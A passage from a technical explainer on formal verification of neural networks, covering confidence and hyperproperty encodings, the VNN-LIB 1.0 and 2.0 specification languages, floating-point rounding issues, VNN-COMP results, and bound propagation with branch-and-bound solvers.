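- *Top-k robustness* requires the same k highest-scoring classes, in any order.

Confidence is calculated with exponentials, which are awkward for solvers built around linear constraints, so Afzal and colleagues replace it with a margin d, the top class's lead over the runner-up. With m classes and a given lead, confidence is highest, at 100 / (1 + e^(−d)), when every other class has a negligible score. It is lowest, at 100 / (1 + (m − 1)·e^(−d)), when every other class ties with the runner-up. A lead below 1.386 therefore guarantees a confidence below 80%. With ten classes, guaranteeing a confidence above 80% takes a lead of more than 3.58.

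Between those two leads, the confidence depends on the other eight scores. The method always uses the cautious limit, so proofs remain sound, but a counterexample may not be real. For relaxed robustness at 80%, the solver searches for an input that gives a wrong class a lead of at least 1.386. With ten classes, the true confidence for such an input might be only 31%, and with a thousand classes the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.4%. Computing the exact softmax for the counterexample shows whether its confidence reaches 80%.

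The resulting condition can have "and" inside "or" inside "and". Expanding it into a list of conjunctions, as DNNV does, can take a great deal of computation, because ten clauses with two alternatives each become 1,024 conjunctions. Afzal and colleagues instead add network layers that follow the nesting. They represent both "and" and "or" as sums of ReLUs, but zero means true for "and", while a positive number means true for "or". To feed one into the other, they subtract its value from a small constant, so that higher values become lower ones. The number of added neurons grows only in proportion to the length of the condition.

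This reversal introduces a small tolerance, η. A proof on the extended network still holds for the original, but a counterexample may fall short of a true violation by up to 2η in the scores. No faulty counterexamples were observed with η set to 0.0001. Nested minimums and maximums would avoid both the expansion and the tolerance, but would require more layers.

The experiments covered 8,870 benchmarks, each pairing a network with a property. On small digit classifiers, the solver Marabou timed out less often when the conditions were encoded as added layers than when they were written directly as constraints. α,β-CROWN had no interface for such conditions, but the added layers let it check them, and it did even better than Marabou. This advantage mostly reflects a stronger solver, so the evidence for the layers themselves comes from the Marabou comparison. That comparison used networks with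 roughly 500 to 1,500 ReLUs because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger ones.

On the largest network, which had 138 million parameters, the solver timed out at every confidence threshold for 11 of the 18 benchmarks. With no threshold, it proved six and refuted one. Richer conditions also led to more timeouts on networks of moderate size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, timeouts rose from 13% for ordinary robustness to 41% for top-2 robustness.

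The solver found violations in 42 of the 45 traffic-sign benchmarks at every confidence threshold, including 98%. One network classified an altered 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence.

### Conditions that compare two runs

Some requirements can't be checked on one input at a time. In the toy system, the alert score should never rise when the other vehicle is further away and everything else stays the same. This is monotonicity, and a counterexample to it is a pair of inputs. The solution is to give the solver two copies of the network and treat the pair as one longer input:

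```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ x1' ≤ 10
0 ≤ x2 ≤ 10
y  = score at (x1, x2)
y' = score at (x1', x2)
y' > y
```

The two copies have the same weights but separate neurons, six ReLUs in all. The solver handles this as an ordinary query about one network with three inputs. The query is unsatisfiable because the score never rises as the distance grows. For each added unit of distance, the third neuron can raise the score by at most 1, while at least one of the first two neurons is always on and lowers it by at least 1.

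Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, generalise this construction. A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs. They place one small helper network before the copies and another after them. The first turns a plain box into the required pairs, for example by taking the minimum and maximum of two distances to put them in order. The second computes a number that is at least zero exactly when the condition holds. They prove that checking the combined network is equivalent to checking the original hyperproperty, but leave experiments to future work.

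Their own formula for monotonicity shows how easy it is to get a condition wrong. It orders one input and leaves all the others free. The toy system would violate the formula as written, because it scores 3 at (4, 2) and 20 at (5, 6). But the score rose because the vehicle was closing faster, not because the distance was larger. The formula must also require the other inputs to be equal.

Global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to receive the same class. But wherever two classes meet, inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together. In a connected input space, only a network that gives every input the same class can satisfy the property.

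One remedy is to limit how much the scores may change instead of requiring the same class. Another, from Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, is to apply the requirement only when the network is confident about the first input:

if x and x′ are close and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

The formula then exempts inputs near a boundary if the network's confidence is low there. It also expresses fairness if x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are otherwise nearly identical. Marabou cannot express "the classes differ" directly, so Athavale and colleagues run a separate query for each class that x might receive.

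The tested networks had up to 50 neurons. A credit-risk network was robust above 75% confidence, even for fairly large changes to the input. A network trained on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, gave different answers for people who differed in ethnicity, even when its confidence exceeded 99%. The solver found that counterexample in 26 seconds but took almost three hours to prove that none existed above 99.9% confidence.

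Their softmax approximation is much better suited to two classes than to many. Apart from a small adjustable term, its error for n classes is at most (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is zero for two classes and 0.5 for ten. The solver might therefore have to prove a ten-class property for approximate confidences down to about 40% to cover true confidences above 90%. However, the soundness theorem also requires an approximate confidence above 50%.

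The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, so the toy network's maximum number of on/off combinations rises from eight to 64. The input region also grows, because the first input can be anywhere. Boetius and Leue note that solvers could not handle global robustness in 2017, but that later work with specialised methods made it feasible.

### Is it still the deployed network?

All these constructions have the solver check a modified network instead of the one that will be deployed. A certifier could object that the proof is about the modified network, and that a bug in the program that modified it could make the proof worthless. For example, if that program left out one of the nine margins, the solver could "prove" the property even though the network still classified some images as the omitted class.

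The added layers only read the original scores, so the equivalence proofs show that a result for the extended network also applies to the original. But those proofs cover the mathematical construction, and a program can implement it incorrectly. DNNV runs the original network on every counterexample to confirm that it violates the original property. This check catches false counterexamples, but not false proofs that the property holds.

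Other checks can narrow that gap. If the program only appends layers, anyone can compare the other layers' weights with those in the deployed file, number by number. They can also run both files on many inputs and check that the sign of the new output matches the condition computed directly from the scores. Folding margins into the final layer makes the weights harder to compare, because it changes the original values and may round them.

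Another option is to leave the network file unchanged and write the condition as constraints. Marabou accepts this, but Afzal and colleagues point out that it ties the user to one solver. The query language *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) is more portable, since a query can name several networks and apply a network more than once. The deployed file stays unchanged, but a solver may still build the combined network internally, where a bug would be harder for an outsider to see.

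## What do the specification languages say, and what do they leave unclear?

Most solvers read properties from files in a common format, VNN-LIB. The competition VNN-COMP adopted the format's first version in 2021, and version 2.0 appeared in December 2025.

### The toy property in VNN-LIB 1.0

The toy system must never raise an alert about a vehicle that is far away and slow. In version 1.0, the query for this property is:

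```
; input region
(assert (>= X0 6.0))
(assert (<= X0 10.0))
(assert (>= X1 0.0))
(assert (<= X1 2.0))

; an output that breaks the condition
(assert (> Y0 0.0))
```

Lines starting with a semicolon are comments. Names starting with X are the network's inputs, and names starting with Y are its outputs. Numbering starts at zero, so the distance x1 becomes X0 and the closing speed x2 becomes X1. Each operator comes before the values it compares, so `(>= X0 6.0)` means X0 ≥ 6. Every "assert" adds one constraint, and a counterexample must satisfy all of them. The last line negates the output condition by requiring a score above zero.

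A separate file stores the weights and ReLUs in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that represents a network as a graph of operations. The toy network's graph multiplies the inputs by weights, adds constants, applies the ReLUs and multiplies by the output weights. The solver receives both files and a time limit.

VNN-LIB's notation comes from SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose logic solvers. An SMT-LIB query is self-contained, so it would have to encode the whole network as formulas. A VNN-LIB file leaves the network out so that the solver can read it from the same ONNX file that will be deployed. To check a retrained network, the user only has to supply a different ONNX file.

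### Four faults in version 1.0

The paper *VNN-LIB 2.0* lists four faults in version 1.0, the first of which is that it has no formal grammar. Each developer wrote a separate parser (the code that reads the file), and the parsers accept slightly different variants of the language. Expert descriptions of version 1.0 also conflict. According to the paper, both versions offer the same arithmetic operations, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the features version 1.0 lacked.

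Small differences between parsers can change a property. Agate, a 2026 competition entry, could not parse strict inequalities such as the one in the toy query's last line. Its user would have to write Y0 ≥ 0 instead, which would count a score of exactly zero as a violation even though the property allows it.

The second fault is that a query can describe only one network, with one input array and one output array. Some benchmarks get around the language's limits by using a modified network. In one, an aircraft controller's output must stay close to a linear function of its input. The modified network has an extra connection that carries the input values through to the output, followed by a linear layer that makes the comparison. In another, about power grids, the condition involves sines and cosines, so the network includes them. The solver then checks the modified network, with the risks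 described in the previous section.

Third, version 1.0 has no number types, so a user cannot state whether the solver should treat the network's values as exact real numbers or as the rounded numbers computers use.

The last fault is the lack of a semantics, a set of rules that derives one exact mathematical problem from each file. Without a semantics, nobody can prove that a solver or a program that generates queries is correct. Its absence also hinders work on checkable proofs, because a proof requires an exact statement.

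### The same property in version 2.0

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network alert
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 6.0) (<= X[0,0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 2.0)))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

The constraints are the same as before, but a declaration now comes first. It names the network "alert" and describes its input as one row of two 32-bit floating-point numbers. X[0,1], the value in row 0 and column 1, is the closing speed.

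These declarations let a type checker catch some mistakes before the solver starts. It would reject X[0,2], because the input has only two columns, but it would accept limits in the wrong units.

The declaration does not refer to an ONNX file. The user links the name "alert" to a file when starting the solver, and X and Y don't have to match any names inside that file, so the user can export the network again without rewriting the query. The solver matches multiple inputs to their declarations by order. If a new export swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, the query still passes the type checker but constrains the wrong inputs.

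### Hidden neurons and several networks

Version 2.0 can also refer to values inside the network. The line

```
(declare-hidden Z float32 [1,3] "sums")
```

makes the toy network's three sums available as Z, provided that the ONNX file calls them "sums". The pattern "the second and third neurons are off", which served earlier as an example of a precondition taken from the network itself, then becomes Z[0,1] ≤ 0 and Z[0,2] ≤ 0. In a deep network, this is much easier than expressing the pattern in terms of the inputs. However, the query now depends on a name inside one particular file, and a new export may change that name.

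For properties that compare two runs of a network, such as monotonicity, the user declares the network twice:

```
(declare-network alert2
  (equal-to alert)
  (declare-input  X2 float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [1,1]))
```

Constraints can then relate X to X2 and Y to Y2. The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same model file, so two different files that compute the same function do not qualify. With "isomorphic-to", the two networks have the same graph but may have different weights, as before and after retraining. With either statement, the solver can transfer bounds from one network to the other.

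The paper also suggests "isomorphic-to" for comparing a network with a quantised version, which uses less precise numbers to save memory. If quantisation changes the type of the outputs, the query cannot compare them directly, because the language does not permit comparisons between values of different types, even between 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers. The comparison works if only the internal numbers change, or if the user declares everything as real numbers.

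### Keeping the language separate from ONNX

A VNN-LIB query has a precise meaning only if the ONNX file has one too. ONNX has no formal semantics, and its developers keep releasing new versions. In 2024, a working group began to define the meaning of a subset of ONNX, but it had announced no release date by 2026.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* deals with this through a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply:

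- its number types, and the set of values that each type covers
- a way to name the values that the operations inside a model produce
- the mathematical function that each model computes
- the meaning of basic arithmetic and comparisons.

The paper defines the rest of the language in terms of this list. If a new ONNX release adds a number type, somebody has to update the network theory for ONNX, but VNN-LIB stays the same. In principle, the language could also work with PyTorch's model files.

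The whole definition is written in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure that its parts fit together. It doesn't define the semantics of ONNX, which remain informal for now, so a query has an exact meaning only once somebody states what function the ONNX file computes.

The query doesn't include an ONNX version either. The solver reads the version from the model file and should stop with an error if two files use different versions. To compare an old deployed network with its newly trained successor, a user may therefore have to convert the old file first, and then the solver no longer checks the exact file in use.

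### From physical units to a query

In both versions of VNN-LIB, a user who writes simple limits on the inputs has to state them in the network's own scaled units. Vehicle, the specification language from the section on input ranges, accepts physical units and converts them. In property 1 of the aircraft networks, the user would write that the distance ρ is at least 55,947.691 feet and that the network's first input is

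x0 = (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261

The query cannot contain ρ, because VNN-LIB only has variables for values in the network. Vehicle's compiler, which produces the queries, therefore rearranges the equation to ρ = 60,261·x0 + 19,791.091. Substituting this into the user's limit gives x0 ≥ 0.6.

The conversion is easy here because each physical quantity has its own input. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give an example in which the inputs mix two quantities. The user asks whether there are positive numbers a0 and a1 for which

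f(a0 + a1, a0 − a1) > 0

In SMT-LIB, a compiler could declare a0 and a1 alongside the network's inputs x0 and x1 and copy the equations as they stand. For VNN-LIB, it has to solve them:

```
x0 = a0 + a1     gives     a0 = (x0 + x1) / 2
x1 = a0 − a1               a1 = (x0 − x1) / 2
```

The conditions a0 > 0 and a1 > 0 then become x0 + x1 > 0 and x0 − x1 > 0, which no longer contain the user's variables.

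The region changes shape in the process. If a0 and a1 each range from 0 to 1, their possible values form a square. In terms of x0 and x1, the square becomes a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The smallest axis-aligned box around the diamond has twice the diamond's area.

### Why eliminating the user's variables is hard

The standard method for solving n linear equations takes roughly n³ steps, so even a small image of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels, requires about 480 million. The compiler avoids most of this work by first treating the image as a single object. If the specification sets the network's input equal to the user's image, one substitution removes all 784 variables. The compiler breaks the image into rows, and the rows into pixels, only if it can't solve for the whole image.

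In tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time for robustness and monotonicity properties grew in proportion to the number of inputs. When Daggitt and colleagues made the compiler work element by element, compiling the robustness property quickly became impractically slow, even for fairly small networks. The ten aircraft properties compiled into 42 queries in less than half a second.

The compiler also has to avoid unnecessary copies of the network. A specification such as "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" applies the network twice, so a literal translation would give the solver two copies to analyse. After removing the user's variables, the compiler looks for copies whose inputs must be equal and merges them.

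A second difficulty is that the equations may not have a unique solution. Suppose a network has one input, x0, and the user sets it to a0 + a1, where a0 and a1 are both positive. Solving for a0 gives a0 = x0 − a1, but no equation is left to determine a1. The published algorithm then stops with an error, although the condition on the input is x0 > 0. More complicated transformations, such as squares, require a more powerful equation solver.

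Vehicle also rejects specifications that nest "for every" and "there is" inside one another, such as "for every distance, there is a closing speed that triggers no alert" in the toy system. Solvers only check whether some input satisfies a list of constraints, and this claim doesn't reduce to such a check.

### A proof over real numbers can fail on a computer

Computers usually run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic, but many solvers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, so a property can hold for that function without holding for the program that runs the network.

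In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose a neuron adds x, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 in that order, where x lies between 0 and 5, and the property requires the result to be at most 6. Over the real numbers the result is always x, so the property is true. But when x = 5, the program rounds the first sum from 100,000,005 to 100,000,008. The second addition then gives 8, so the property is false.

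Trained networks rarely contain such extreme weights, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. The errors matter when a network satisfies a property by a margin smaller than the error.

Version 2.0 lets the user choose the number type. A query with the type float32 is about floating-point numbers. With the type "real", the solver may treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and the user accepts that the answer may be wrong for the program. *VNN-LIB 2.0* justifies this compromise by arguing that a stricter rule would exclude many existing solvers.

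Even in float32, whether the property holds can depend on the order of the additions. If the program adds 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 first, they cancel exactly and the result at x = 5 is 5, so the property is true again.

Rounding can also invalidate Vehicle's elimination step. With a0 = 100,000,000 and a1 = 3, a0 + a1 and a0 − a1 both round to 100,000,000. The compiled query requires x0 − x1 to be positive, but here it is zero, so the query excludes this case even though a1 is positive. Daggitt and colleagues state that their algorithm is sound for any number type if its equation solver is sound for that type, but ordinary algebra is not sound for floating-point numbers.

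A few solvers account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, gives results that its developers say are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They make no such claim for GPUs, which it can use on larger problems. A more direct approach is to write the network as a program, for example in C, and check it with tools that verify ordinary software. A proof then covers the program's order of operations, but the tool has to model every rounding step, which makes the problem much harder.

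### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

This problem arose in the 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The other seven competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for.

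While preparing the results, the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier years, and they attributed it to rounding. They therefore published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property exactly when the organisers ran it again. In the other, they allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows the regular track, where the best tool on each benchmark earns 100 points:

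| Tool | Score, exact | Score, with tolerance | Incorrect, exact | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The ranking hardly changed. As Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants, only the fifth and sixth places swapped.

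The individual answers changed much more. With the tolerance, incorrect results rose by 433 and accepted "unsat" answers fell by 433. The number of accepted counterexamples stayed the same for every tool. SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers rest on sampling, accounts for 382 of the changes. The other 51 came from four tools that rely mainly on proof methods. Some of these answers may well be correct proofs of the exact property, counted as wrong only because the tolerance made the property slightly stricter.

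The 2026 rules, described in the first section, remove much of this conflict. The organisers also fixed the version of the software that runs each counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but that validity still depends on the software and hardware. For a real product, the machine that matters is the one that will run the network, and a counterexample that works only on that machine is still a failure.

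### Who can read version 2.0?

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN won the regular track again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 and gave no incorrect answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6.

Reading and writing the files correctly can matter as much as the search. Agate had 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and it finished with no points. Its developer blames part of this on a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output.

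*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) describes steps meant to make the move to version 2.0 easy for developers. The release included free parsers for several programming languages, which were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. Daggitt also planned to send a team of students to help upgrade solvers. The standard has common commands that a solver can use to report which features it supports, so a tool that handles only single networks can still adopt the new format.

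Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 has been widely adopted, but the regular track is weak evidence for this. All 24 of its benchmarks were available in both versions, and tools used the old files whenever the new ones contained something they didn't recognize.

The extended track is more informative, because four of its six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, these four test the new features: nonlinear constraints, networks with the same graph, monotonicity and several kinds of input. Only six tools scored in this track. α,β-CROWN scored highest on every benchmark, so it must have solved queries in the new format. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each scored more than the 200 points available from the two older benchmarks, so they must have too. CORA's developers list two of the new benchmarks, but neither of the older ones, among those they entered. At least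 five of the 13 tools can therefore solve version 2.0 queries.

SobolBox still accepts only version 1.0. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027, which would leave such tools with no file they can read.

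## How do input ranges let a solver rule out cases?

A solver first uses the input ranges to calculate a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. If the weighted sum going into a ReLU stays above zero across those ranges, the neuron is always on. If it stays below zero, the neuron is always off. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the solver never has to consider its other state.

### Interval arithmetic

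The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, the solver sets every input with a positive weight to its upper limit and every input with a negative weight to its lower limit. Swapping the limits gives the smallest value. For the toy alert system, with x1 from 6 to 10 and x2 from 0 to 2:

```
                       smallest             largest
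z1 = x1 − x2 − 2       6 − 2 − 2  =  2      10 − 0 − 2 =  8     always on
z2 = x2 − x1 + 3       0 − 10 + 3 = −7      2 − 6 + 3  = −1     always off
z3 = x1 + 2·x2 − 9     6 + 0 − 9  = −3      10 + 4 − 9 =  5     unstable
```

So h1 equals z1, h2 is zero, and only the third neuron can be either on or off. Six small sums have reduced the eight on/off combinations to two.

How many cases the solver can rule out depends on the input ranges. If both inputs could take any value from 0 to 10, z1 would range from −12 to 8, z2 from −7 to 13 and z3 from −9 to 21, and all three neurons would be unstable.

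The solver then propagates these ranges through the network. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u), so h1 lies between 2 and 8 and h3 between 0 and 5. Since h2 = 0, the score is y = −h1 + h3, and interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of −2 + 5 = 3. The property requires y ≤ 0, so this bound is too loose to prove it.

The limit of 3 is too high because no single input produces it. h1 is 2 only at the corner (6, 2), and h3 is 5 only at (10, 2). Interval arithmetic keeps one range per neuron and ignores that both neurons depend on x1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that interval arithmetic is exact for the sums in the first layer, because the inputs of a box vary independently. The errors begin in the next layer, and loose bounds there lead to looser bounds in later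 layers.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation keeps formulas for as long as possible and inserts the input ranges only at the end. The stable neurons cause no difficulty, because their formulas are already linear:

y = −(x1 − x2 − 2) + h3 = −x1 + x2 + 2 + h3

The unstable neuron h3 = max(0, z3) is not linear, so the solver needs a straight line that never falls below it. Suppose z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of max(0, z) is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies on or above the whole graph. It rises by u over a width of u − l, so

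h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is called the triangle relaxation. It includes every value the ReLU can produce and some that it can't.

For the third neuron, l is −3 and u is 5, so

```
h3 ≤ 5·(z3 + 3) / 8  =  0.625·x1 + 1.25·x2 − 3.75

y  ≤ −0.375·x1 + 2.25·x2 − 1.75
```

The last line has a maximum of 0.5, at x1 = 6 and x2 = 2. This bound is much better than 3, but it still doesn't prove the property. At that corner z3 is 1, so the real h3 is also 1, but the triangle allows h3 to be as high as 2.5. The difference of 1.5 raises the score from its true value of −1 to 0.5.

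A lower limit on the score requires a line below the ReLU instead. The bound h ≥ α·z holds for any α between 0 and 1, but the choice of α affects how tight the limit is. In the toy network, α = 0 gives y ≥ −8 and α = 1 gives y ≥ −7, which is exact because the score at (9, 0) is −7. The alert property doesn't need this limit, but in a deeper network a neuron can enter a later sum with a negative weight, and then even an upper limit on the output depends on the neuron's lower line. α-CROWN, a bound-propagation method in the CROWN family, adjusts the slopes of these lines to tighten the limits.

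In a deep network, the solver starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with an upper or a lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this process, called back-substitution, on a small network. One of its neurons computes

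max(0, a + b) + max(0, a − b)

where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 4. With back-substitution, b cancels out and the limit becomes a + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2.

The remaining error comes from adding the two lines. Each line touches its own ReLU at both ends, but their sum is always at least 1 above the true sum. Zelazny and colleagues' tool, DeepMIP, uses an optimisation solver to find a lower bound on such gaps, then subtracts that bound. Subtracting 1 here gives a + 1, and so the exact maximum of 2. This method requires solving an extra optimisation problem at each step of the substitution.

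Another way to get tighter bounds is to give a linear programming solver the full triangle for every unstable ReLU and have it maximize a neuron's value. This is slower, so Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and linear programming only for neurons whose sign is still unknown. Once a neuron is known to be always on or always off, tighter bounds on it do not simplify its ReLU further.

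### Splitting into cases

The toy property needs one more step. The solver splits the query into a case where the third neuron is off and a case where it is on:

```
off:  h3 = 0      y = −x1 + x2 + 2                          at most −2
on:   h3 = z3     y = −x1 + x2 + 2 + (x1 + 2·x2 − 9)
                    = 3·x2 − 7                              at most −1
```

The score is below zero in both cases, so a single split proves the property. The bounds are much tighter than 0.5 because neither case needs the triangle relaxation.

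Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary. The solver keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original query, and works through it:

1. Take a case from the list and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the output condition, or show that no input fits the case, drop it.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the case, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise, split the case on an unstable neuron and add both halves to the list.

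If the list becomes empty, the solver has proved the property. The process must end, because each split removes at least one unstable neuron, and a linear program settles any case with no unstable neurons left.

With n unstable neurons, a solver can still face 2^n cases. Good bounds let it rule out whole groups of them early. If a query has 20 unstable neurons and the solver rules out a case after three splits, it avoids checking the 2^17 (about 131,000) combinations of the other 17.

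### Splitting the inputs instead

A solver can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. If it cuts the toy region at x2 = 1, z3 ranges from −3 to 3 in the lower half and from −1 to 5 in the upper half. The third neuron is still unstable in both halves, but its triangle is smaller. Linear bound propagation now shows that the score is at most −2 in the lower half and −0.33 in the upper half, which proves the property. A cut at x1 = 8 also proves it but leaves no margin, since the upper bounds on the score are 0 and −0.67 and the property allows a score of exactly zero.

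Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of an aircraft network's five inputs produces 32 boxes, and each box can tighten the bounds on all 300 ReLUs at once. Doing the same for every pixel of a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784 boxes, so solvers for image networks usually split neurons instead. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that an input split is especially useful when it makes many neurons stable.

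Unlike input splitting, neuron splitting is also guaranteed to finish. If the true maximum equals the permitted limit, a solver that only halves input boxes may keep halving them forever.

### How many neurons are unstable in practice?

Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable neurons in networks that classify handwritten digits. Each query asked whether changing every pixel by at most 0.1 could alter the classification. The table gives averages over the test images:

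| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | to tighten provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional | on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional | to tighten provable bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 s |
| Two hidden layers | on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.69 s |
| One hidden layer | to tighten provable bounds, by another method | 500 | 298 | 312.43 s |

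A network's total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064.

The first two rows compare networks of identical shape on regions of the same size, so the 39-fold difference in solving time comes from how the networks were trained, not from region size. The faster network was trained to minimise an upper limit on the worst error anywhere in the region, which favours weights that give tight bounds. The slower one was trained on altered images found by an attack, which rewards correct answers but not tight bounds. The unstable neurons may not account for the whole gap, since the solver also ruled out fewer wrong digits in advance for the slower network (about three, compared with six or seven).

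The easier network was also less accurate. It misclassified 1.89% of unaltered test images, against 0.96% for the other.

Enlarging the input region of a fixed network never narrows a neuron's true range, so a neuron that is stable on a large box is stable on every smaller box inside it. Training can offset much of this effect. When Tjeng and colleagues tested small convolutional networks trained for pixel changes of up to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the checks took an average of 7.32, 5.13 and 5.07 seconds. But the error on unaltered images rose to 4.23%, 11.40% and 26.13%, so the larger regions were quick to check only because the networks had become much worse classifiers.

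Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, studied a robot that steers using distance readings from a laser scanner. They listed every on/off pattern of the network's neurons that could occur while the robot was in a given region of its workspace. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of about 4.3 billion patterns could occur in one region. For a larger network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, the number ranged from 3 to 55 across eight regions and generally grew with the region's size.

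They also recorded which combinations of neuron states were impossible in each region, so that later queries could skip them. On a three-layer network of 32 neurons, this cut one query from 389 seconds to 0.39, after 5.7 seconds of preparation. On a three-layer network of 62 neurons, preparation took three and a half hours, and the query then took 59 seconds. Without preparation, the same query had not finished after an hour. Preparation this long makes sense only if many queries concern the same region.

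### Choosing better splits

The order of the splits can matter as much as the bounds. If an early split makes little progress, the solver has to do almost the same work twice, once in each half. Many solvers use a quick estimate called BaBSR to score every unstable neuron. A more careful method, filtered smart branching, takes the neurons with the best estimates, tries a split on each and compares the resulting bounds.

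Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the trial to two successive splits. Because this is expensive, their solvers do it only near the top of the search, for 10 or 15 candidate neurons, and then return to a cheaper method. In the solver Marabou, a trial split that makes a further neurons stable in one half and b in the other gets the score

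a·b / (a + b + 1)

This scoring favours balanced splits, because the solver has to prove both halves. A split with five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while a split with nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8.

In Marabou, adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark about neuron activation patterns. With another base method, lookahead raised the number from 82 to 94 out of 120 on networks used in computer systems. On the four sets of 500 queries about digits, the change ranged from 3 fewer solved queries to 11 more. The gain from 30 to 47 may be partly luck, because when Davis and colleagues varied the lookahead depth setting, Marabou solved 47 queries at a depth of 5 but only 36 at a depth of 4 or 6.

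α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, already used filtered smart branching, so it had less to gain. It solved 619 of 1,072 queries instead of 617, although proofs that needed branch and bound were on average 15% to 24% faster, depending on the benchmark. Lookahead is wasted on easy queries: one in Marabou went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48. A hard one went from 538 seconds to 66, of which lookahead took only 7.

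Trial splits can also reveal facts that hold whatever the solver does next. If a neuron is off in both halves of a trial, it is off in the whole case. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) look for such facts in a separate step before the main search. For each unstable neuron, the solver tries both states, on and off, and checks what follows from each. If one state is impossible, the neuron must be in the other. If one state forces a second neuron on or off, the solver records the implication.

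In the toy network, for example, the first two neurons cannot both be off, so if the first is off, the second must be on.

The solver passes the recorded implications to a fast program for true/false logic. If the choices made so far in a case contradict these implications, the solver can drop the case without computing any bounds. The implications also help it shorten cuts, which are combinations of neuron states that it has already proved impossible. A cut that involves two neurons rules out far more cases than one that involves ten.

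In Marabou, the method increased the number of properties proved on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proved before | Proved after | Counterexamples before | Counterexamples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| Handwritten digits | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |

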